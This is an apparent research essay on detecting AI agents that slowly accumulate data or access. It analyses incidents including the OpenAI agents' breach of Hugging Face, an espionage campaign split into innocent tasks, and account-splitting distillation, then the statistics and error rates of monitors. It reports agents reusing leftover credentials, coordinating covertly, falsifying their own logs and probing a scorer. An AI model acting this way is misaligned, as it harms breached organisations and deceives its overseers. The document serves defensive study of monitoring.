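Key material left by one run remained usable after that run was stopped. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the store. They used it to regain administrator rights, which their own run had started without. A count kept for the store, covering every credential left there by anyone, would have included this material.

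Knowledge may also have survived in the research model itself, where a count of files would not detect it. OpenAI trained the model while agents had the first message board and internet access. After the rebuild, agents using that model found a new way to create a board. A later review of one of the model's training runs found that probing of out-of-bounds infrastructure and serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents had both become more common as training went on. If training had rewarded these habits, deleting the notes would not have removed them.

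Most of the tasks discussed on the message board were ones that no model has ever solved. These tasks, some of which may be impossible, make up 198 of the 898 (22%) in OpenAI's version of the test, but they accounted for 93% of those discussed. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. A monitor could reasonably pay more attention to an agent that has been stuck for a long time, though many stuck agents will be harmless.

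Some agents tried to alter the logs of their own actions. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated were falsified in places, always on a small scale, with a different command substituted for the one the agent appeared to run. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors receive. These findings are hard to reconcile without knowing which records each organisation compared. Either way, a monitor should use logs from a system that the agent can't write to.

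### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system with detecting an intrusion by correlating several signals, none of which identified it alone. The system uses a language model to sort security signals from everyday noise.

Other accounts suggest that this came later than it should have. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several layers of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals, but the signals' priority stayed too low for staff to see the whole attack while it was happening. Evron also reports alerts at the wrong level of criticality in *Lessons Learned from the Hugging Face Security Team*, based on a briefing the team gave to security chiefs. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* describes a slightly different failure, in which the system connected the signals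 but didn't alert the on-call team. All three accounts are second-hand, but they agree that the tools detected more than staff were told.

The weekend timing probably didn't help. The busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 actions. Staff had already cut off network access by the time of the last recorded action on Monday afternoon, about 58 hours after an agent first obtained production credentials. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

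The early reconnaissance was the part of the incident that most resembled slow accumulation. Rob Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, writes in an article for SANS, a security training organisation, that it consisted of low-confidence probes that each fell below the thresholds for escalation. Lowering those thresholds would have risked more false alarms because, as Evron notes, legitimate use of a platform for AI agents looks much like an attack.

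Lee recommends decoy credentials and systems instead. They might work well against agents like these, which tested many of the credentials they found.

The agents had encoded much of what they sent, so a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the exposed credentials, according to noze. Staff could recover the rest once they had reproduced the encoding. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours rather than days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data, so it switched to an open-weight model running on its own computers.

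Even a full record of actions can leave the motive unclear. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a summary in which Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR, which could also read the agents' reasoning, found that their main aim seemed to be learning how the automated scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce the right answers but expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. This difference in motive matters when a monitor tries to predict what an agent will look for next.

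### What OpenAI changed

To improve detection and response, OpenAI is restricting network access and adding sensors, tripwires based on deception and a common baseline of monitoring for its research systems. It is also extending its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which had concentrated on internal coding work, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The monitors also examine actions and sequences of activity.

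The new rules for responders may matter more. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under this rule, responders would have been expected to pause the 27 June run, because they had confirmed that the agents were using the store improperly. OpenAI is also writing escalation criteria that include unauthorised coordination between agents or runs.

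None of the measures tracks the total credentials and access that agents hold as a group. A monitor could flag each attempt to share a credential without measuring what the group could access.

OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents often wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing. One wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", and METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

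Still, OpenAI built the monitor and made this estimate in retrospect, after studying the incident and improving its methods for finding this kind of behaviour. It gives no false-alarm rate with the estimate. The new message board appeared about two and a half days before the breach, so the estimate allows the monitor up to a day and a half from the first post to detect the behaviour. A page would have helped only if someone acted on it. The useful test will be how the monitor performs on new incidents that nobody used to develop it.

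### An espionage campaign split into tasks

The state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 used steps that looked more innocent. The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. Each Claude agent received a technical task that, in Anthropic's words, "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The operators' own software kept track of the whole attack and combined the results across sessions.

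Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because its activity was sustained. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, several per second, and Claude carried out an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. A slower campaign would have had a much less noticeable request rate. Anthropic doesn't say when the operation began, so the detection delay is unknown. After detecting it, Anthropic took another ten days to map its full extent, banning accounts as it identified them. It confirmed successful intrusions at a handful of the roughly 30 targets.

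Anthropic also noticed that Claude was taking in far more data than it was writing out, which confirmed that it was analysing stolen information rather than explaining things to a person. Other organisations could easily check for this using the token counts in a standard log. But a legitimate agent that summarises long documents also takes in far more than it writes, so each agent should be compared with others doing the same kind of work.

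Counting stolen credentials would have been harder, because Claude sometimes reported obtaining credentials that didn't work. A monitor that relied on the agents' notes would therefore have overestimated their access. Sign-in records would be more reliable, but the targets held those, so they were in the best position to measure the damage. Anthropic could see only the use of Claude, but it was in the best position to recognise the campaign because each target could see only the attack on itself.

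### Copying a model through 24,000 accounts

In the largest of these cases, described in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of collecting Claude's answers to copy its abilities, through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and developers often use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models.

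The 24,000 accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which might not stand out for a busy customer. Under the square-root limit, splitting a fixed amount of work among that many separately monitored accounts lets about 155 times as much excess go undetected as doing it all from one account.

The individual prompts were unremarkable too. In Anthropic's example, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give complete reasoning, as many paying customers might. The prompt became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The table shows the clues Anthropic describes for each campaign.

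| Company accused | Exchanges | Clues |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Identical patterns, shared payment methods, coordinated timing and request metadata |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure clues and timing that matched its public product plans |

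Anthropic made the attributions itself, and it competes with all three companies. But its choice of clues is informative whoever was responsible, because most of them connect accounts or identify their operator rather than showing that a particular prompt was harmful. Payment details and timing linked the accounts, and a monitor needs such a link before it can combine evidence from separate identities.

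Such links are incomplete. Anthropic found that Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise because it used a mix of account types. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account in such a network, another replaced it. Banning one account therefore works like a monitor that resets after an alarm.

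Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also try new models, so a switch alone wouldn't identify an account as part of a campaign, but many accounts that switch in the same way at the same time are more likely to be coordinated. Anthropic has since built tools to detect coordination across many accounts, along with classifiers for patterns typical of copying.

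### Cases that nobody reports

METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This count excludes incidents that nobody detected, and an agent that gathers data slowly is more likely to go undetected.

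Known cases can badly underrepresent slow campaigns. If slow and fast campaigns were equally common, and defenders discovered 90% of the fast ones but only 5% of the slow ones, fast campaigns would make up 18 of every 19 known cases. The speed of the attack on Hugging Face and of the espionage campaign is therefore poor evidence that agents rarely accumulate data or access slowly. Case reports also can't show a monitor's detection rate, because nobody knows how many campaigns it missed, and they seldom include the number of harmless agents or customers that set off the same alerts.

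Searching old logs with new methods can recover some of the missing cases. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs and found that agents wrote the first file to the store on 20 April, 82 days before the breach. Such a search can find only activity that the logs recorded and that investigators have learned to recognise.

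## What false alarms cost

Almost every agent an organisation monitors is doing nothing wrong, so even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Alarms caused by chance are easy to prevent, but those caused by real, innocent changes in an agent's work are much harder to avoid. A person or a system has to deal with each of them.

### The base-rate problem

The base rate is the share of monitored agents or sessions that are in fact doing wrong. Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are true:

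P(bad | alarm) = P(alarm | bad) P(bad) / [P(alarm | bad) P(bad) + P(alarm | harmless) P(harmless)].

When harmful activity is very rare, the share of alarms that are true depends mainly on the false-alarm rate, the fraction of harmless events that get flagged. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), imagines a small network that produces a million log entries a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. If a detector catches all 20 and wrongly flags one harmless entry in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are true. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% are. Missing some intrusions lowers the share much less. At the lower false-alarm rate, a detector that catches only 70% of intrusions is still right in about 58% of its alarms. Axelsson cites research on power station and factory operators, which suggests that most people lose faith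 in an alarm well before half its warnings are false.

A company with 10,000 agents that each take 1,000 steps a day has 10 million steps a day to monitor. A classifier that judges each step separately and wrongly flags 0.1% of them raises 10,000 false alarms a day, with about 6,300 agents setting off at least one. A CUSUM that runs for an average of a million steps before a false alarm raises at most about ten a day.

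Suppose an agent starts to accumulate data on one agent-day in 100,000. The company then has one new case every ten days, and in that time CUSUM raises up to 100 false alarms. Even if CUSUM catches every case, only about 1% of its alarms are true.

False alarms can be an even bigger problem in real organisations. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 115 million network alerts that one security operations centre (SOC), a team that reviews security alerts, received between 2018 and 2022. According to Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, only about 0.01% of the daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

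### Chance alarms are cheap to prevent

CUSUM's threshold grows only with the logarithm of the run length. Increasing the run length from a million steps to a billion raises the threshold by half, from 13.8 to 20.7. In the running example, detecting a rise from 1% to 2% then takes about 5,290 steps instead of 3,530, and the agent collects 53 excess records instead of 35.

In return, the whole company gets at most one false alarm every 100 days. There are ten real cases in that time, so about 91% of alarms are true if each case lasts long enough for CUSUM to catch it. Raising that share from 1% to 91% is well worth 18 extra records per case in most settings, but not if one of those records is an administrator's password.

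The calculation depends on a correct model of normal behaviour. If steps were independent and the baseline exact, even the lower threshold of 13.8 would give only about one false alarm every 40 days across the company. If restricted records come in bursts of five and the monitor doesn't account for this, the same threshold gives more than 330 a day. Checking how files cluster in ordinary work may therefore help more than adjusting the threshold in any way.

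### Error control across many agents

A guarantee for one agent or run doesn't limit the total number of mistakes. For example, Sadhuka and colleagues control the chance of a false alarm in each run, but a 1% limit still permits an average of 100 false alarms in 10,000 successful runs.

An organisation could instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged agents that are following their baselines. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced this idea in 1995, and Ruodu Wang and Aaditya Ramdas later adapted their method to e-values. An e-value, such as the current value of an e-process, is a measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the agent is following its baseline.

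To review *m* agents with a target rate of α, the monitor ranks them by e-value. It then finds the largest *k* for which the top *k* agents all have e-values of at least

m/(kα),

and flags those *k* agents. The proof is short. Each wrongly flagged agent adds 1/*k* to the share of false flags. Its e-value *e* is at least m/(kα), so 1/*k* is at most αe/m. The expected value of *e* is at most 1 for each innocent agent, and there are at most *m* of them, so the expected share of false flags is at most α. Nothing in this argument requires the agents to be independent, which is fortunate because many share a model, instructions and data.

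With 10,000 agents and a 10% target, the monitor flags a lone offender only once its e-value reaches 100,000. If 100 agents are accumulating data at once, the threshold for each is only 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, that is 40% less evidence per agent, so the monitor detects a widespread problem sooner.

An e-detector's expected value under the baseline can grow with the number of steps, so dividing the e-detector by that number gives a valid e-value at a review on a fixed date. After a month of 30,000 steps, a lone agent's e-detector would have to reach three billion, slightly above the threshold for a run length of a billion.

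Even when a detection rule holds the false discovery rate to 10%, far more than 10% of its flags can be false over time. When no agent is doing wrong, every flag is false, and the rule only limits the chance of raising any flags to 10%. If the company reviews its agents daily and has one real case every ten days, the nine clean reviews can together produce false flags almost as often as the tenth produces a true one, so about half of all flags could be false.

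### Real but innocent changes

Under all of these methods, a new assignment counts as a correct discovery if it changes how often an agent reads restricted records. If each of the 10,000 agents gets a new kind of task every 100 days, and one new task in ten raises the agent's read rate enough to set off CUSUM, that adds ten alarms a day. Raising the run length to a billion delays most of these alarms by about two days but prevents few of them. With these alarms included, the share of true alarms drops from 91% back to about 1%.

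Security analysts already have this problem. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners who work in security operations centres (SOCs) and interviewed 21 at seven SOCs, five of them in the UK. The figure in the title comes from one lead analyst, who described 99% of the alarms at work as false positives. Interviewees distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant to security had happened, from "benign triggers", where a rule had worked correctly but the activity was legitimate. Alahmadi and colleagues attribute most of the 99% to benign triggers.

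One customer sold a piece of furniture whose name contained "drop table", which is also a database command, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. At another SOC, analysts investigated a flood of unusual network traffic that came from a newly installed security tool nobody had told them about. In the survey, 15 of the 20 practitioners agreed that keeping up with network changes was difficult but necessary for judging alerts, and one disagreed.

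The sample was small, and it wasn't random because senior managers passed the invitations along. Estimates of the share of real threats also varied widely, from one in 100 alerts to 50 in 200. Still, the distinction matters for agents, because a better statistical test won't help much if the monitor has no record that someone changed the agent's work.

Separate baselines for each kind of task would remove many of these alarms, but they need a lot of data. If 1% of steps involve a restricted record, estimating that rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 10,000 steps, including about 100 that involve restricted records. One agent takes ten days to produce that many steps. If it divides its time equally among 20 kinds of task, it takes 200 days to produce that many for each kind. A hundred agents doing the same kind of task would together produce them in less than two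 and a half hours. Pooling similar agents is therefore the only practical way to build detailed baselines quickly, despite the risk that the agents share a fault.

A new model, prompt or tool can change every agent's behavior on the same day. The company could first try the update on a small group of agents and have them repeat a fixed set of tasks whose required records staff already know. This test would separate the effect of the update from changes in the agents' assignments, and it would avoid recalibrating the detector on logs that may already contain a slow leak.

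Axelsson warned in 2000 that an attacker could teach a self-learning detector to accept misuse. Analysts can make the same mistake. If they attribute each doubling of an agent's rate to new work and reset the baseline, the rate rises from 1% to 32% after five dismissed alarms. Exceptions also tend to outlast the reason for them. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that rules for suppressing false positives accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules.

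A dismissed alarm should therefore lead to a narrow exception with an expiry date. For example, the exception could let one agent read one table in up to 2% of its steps until the project ends. A comparison with the original baseline would keep flagging legitimate changes, but someone could review those every few months instead of every day.

### What repeated alarms do to people

Frequent false alarms make it easier to miss a true one. Alahmadi and colleagues recall the 2013 theft of customers' card data from Target, an American retailer. Target's new detection tool found the malware, and the security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where staff took no action. The Minneapolis staff may have distrusted the tool, but a single case can't show that false alarms were to blame.

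*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment that provides more direct evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers to work with Claude Code, which asked for permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the command in one request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

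The testers weren't security analysts and had no projects of their own at risk, so these rates may be too pessimistic for trained staff. Testers who received 50 requests may also have differed from those who received only a few. But ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of such requests, so there is little reason to expect them to consider each one carefully.

Ndichu and colleagues describe analysts coping with too many alerts by creating blanket suppression rules, skimming by severity and relying too heavily on the severity scores their tools assign. All three habits would make slow accumulation easier to miss, because it produces weak signals that a tool is likely to rate as minor.

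A review of AI methods for filtering, ranking and connecting alerts started with 1,842 records from 2015 to 2026 and retained 119, including 87 core studies with quantitative results. Only a small part of the core evidence comes from working security operations centers, and much of the rest relies on public benchmarks or simulations. Claims that AI will solve alert fatigue therefore have much less support than one would expect from the number of studies.

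Ranking alerts can help people use limited time well. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested a method that scores each alert partly by what else has happened to the same user or computer. The score rises when many alerts occur close together, or when they are varied, rare or irregular. It also includes each rule's severity level. Across eight datasets, one from a company and the others from test networks, the combined score had an average AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone.

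This is a large improvement, but with an AUC of 0.92, an average of 1,200 false alerts in a queue of 15,000 would still rank above each true one. The method also only adds up alerts that rules have already raised, so it can't detect an agent whose steps set off no rules.

### Error rates of monitors in daily use

The clearest published figures for working agents come from monitors that approve or block individual actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage monitor. A fast filter wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless tool calls, and a slower check reasons about the flagged calls. The second stage cuts the false-positive rate to 0.4% but increases the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

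The false-positive rate comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. The miss rate comes from only 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what its user wanted, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

Harder cases produced much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the agent 128 tasks with deliberately unclear scope or risk. Of the 160 actions the classifier judged, it blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones and missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones. These results don't contradict Anthropic's, since ambiguous tasks are probably a small part of everyday work, but they show that an average error rate can hide a much higher one on ambiguous tasks.

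OpenAI has a similar monitor for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted environment and needed no review. The monitor reviewed the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

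| Monitor | Test | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10,000 real tool calls | 0.4% | not measured |
| Claude Code | 52 real cases of overstepping | not measured | 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | not measured | 5.7% |
| Claude Code | Dangerous commands from the tester experiment | not measured | 11% |
| Claude Code | Ambiguous tasks | 31.9% | 70.3% |
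| Codex | 720 real requests | at most about 1% | not measured |
| Codex | Synthetic cases of overstepping | not measured | 9.7% |

The 1% for Codex is an upper limit because some of the seven denials may have been correct. It is also unclear how many denials were correct in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, in which a customer's team found a denial in roughly 10% of its sessions. With a false-positive rate of 0.4%, harmless sessions of only 26 tool calls would produce the same figure, though Anthropic treats it as evidence that the classifier works.

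At that rate, the company with 10 million steps a day would have 40,000 false blocks. If a person had to spend five minutes on each, the company would need more than 400 people reviewing them full-time. These false blocks are tolerable only because a blocked agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to continue. Claude Code involves a person after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. If false blocks were independent, three in a row would occur less than once a day across the whole company. The true number is probably higher, because an agent that retries a blocked step may trigger the same rule again.

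None of these figures measures how well the monitors would detect slow accumulation. Claude Code allows ordinary file reads without running the classifier, and the Codex monitor doesn't review actions that stay inside the restricted environment. Both choices reduce false alarms, but an agent could read far more than its task requires without either monitor reviewing any of those reads.

### Matching the response to the evidence

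An alarm that is true only 1% of the time may still be worth acting on. Suppose a pause costs the company $100 in lost work and prevents a $100,000 loss if the agent is doing wrong. The pause is worth its cost if the probability of wrongdoing is above about 0.1%. It is a much worse idea to ask a tired analyst to take 99 false alarms seriously for every true one. Alarms with a low chance of being true should therefore trigger inexpensive automatic responses before they reach a person.

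*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that, with human intruders, acting on every signal is too costly when few users are hackers, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes a waiting-time policy for responding to signals. A sequential test already includes such a policy and can have several thresholds instead of one.

The table gives possible thresholds for the running example, in which the rate rises from 1% to 2%. The run lengths are illustrative, and the last column covers all 10,000 agents.

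| Response | Run length (steps) | Delay (steps) | Excess records | Chance alarms per day, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log more detail | 1,000 | 1,760 | 18 | 10,000 |
| Ask another model | 10,000 | 2,350 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Narrow access | 1 million | 3,530 | 35 | 10 |
| Pause the agent | 100 million | 4,710 | 47 | 0.1 |
| Revoke its access | 10 billion | 5,880 | 59 | 0.001 |

Wrongful revocations are ten million times rarer than unnecessary logging, but the agent collects only about three times as many excess records before it loses access as before logging begins. The company can therefore be very cautious about revoking access, the most disruptive response, provided that it starts the milder ones early.

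Another model can help review alerts because it can examine the task and the files, which a count can't do. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a triage agent that reads the original request, tool activity and approval decisions behind an alert, then helps the security team separate expected behaviour and honest mistakes from cases that need escalation. If a detector raised ten false alarms a day and 1% of all its alarms were true, a model that dismissed 95% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the true ones would raise the share of true alarms to about 15%.

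The delay and expense depend mostly on how often the company asks for a review. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a model reads a report of what a command did in an isolated test environment, then decides whether to approve it. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, and the model cost about $0.02 per task. For an agent that takes 1,000 steps a day, reviewing every step this way would add about 53 minutes of waiting, while reviewing a few flagged steps would add almost none. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents.

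Partnership on AI recommends stronger controls when the stakes are high, the action is irreversible or the agent has broad powers. This suggests that when an agent gathers data slowly, transfers need stronger controls than reads. An agent that has read too many files may not yet have caused any harm, so narrowing its access to the current task may be enough. Once it sends the files outside the organisation, nobody can reliably get them back, so a pause just before a transfer is easier to justify, even on weaker evidence.

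Narrowing an agent's access can also produce evidence. If the agent has a legitimate need for the records it can no longer reach, it will usually fail at its task or ask for them, and its user can explain why it needs them. If the work continues normally, the agent probably didn't need them, although this doesn't show that it was collecting them on purpose.

### The privacy cost of long records

Detecting slow accumulation requires keeping a log for a long time, and that log can become a large collection of sensitive data. If 1% of the company's steps read a restricted record and the log keeps the contents, the log gains 100,000 copies a day, or more than 36 million a year. Anyone who broke into it could get the data that the monitor is supposed to stop agents from gathering, all in one place. The log would also reveal what employees had asked their agents to do. Laws such as the EU's General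 Data Protection Regulation also limit how long organisations may keep personal data.

A monitor needs much less than this for most of its work. CUSUM stores one number per agent. To count distinct records, the monitor can store a keyed hash of each record's identifier, which outsiders can't recompute without the secret key. Giving a monitor more content doesn't always help it detect overstepping. Anthropic's classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and it caught overstepping less well when the agent's own messages and the tool results were added.

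Investigators, however, may need the contents of an agent's work, which the monitor can do without. A running total can't show whether 35 extra medical files belonged to one insurance claim or to 35 strangers, and the company can't apply a new detection method to contents it has deleted. A reasonable compromise is to keep totals and hashed identifiers for years but contents for only a few weeks, unless an alarm gives a reason to preserve them. Under that policy, logging more detail, the cheapest response in the table, also reduces privacy, because up to 10,000 chance alarms a day could preserve the contents of a great deal of innocent work.
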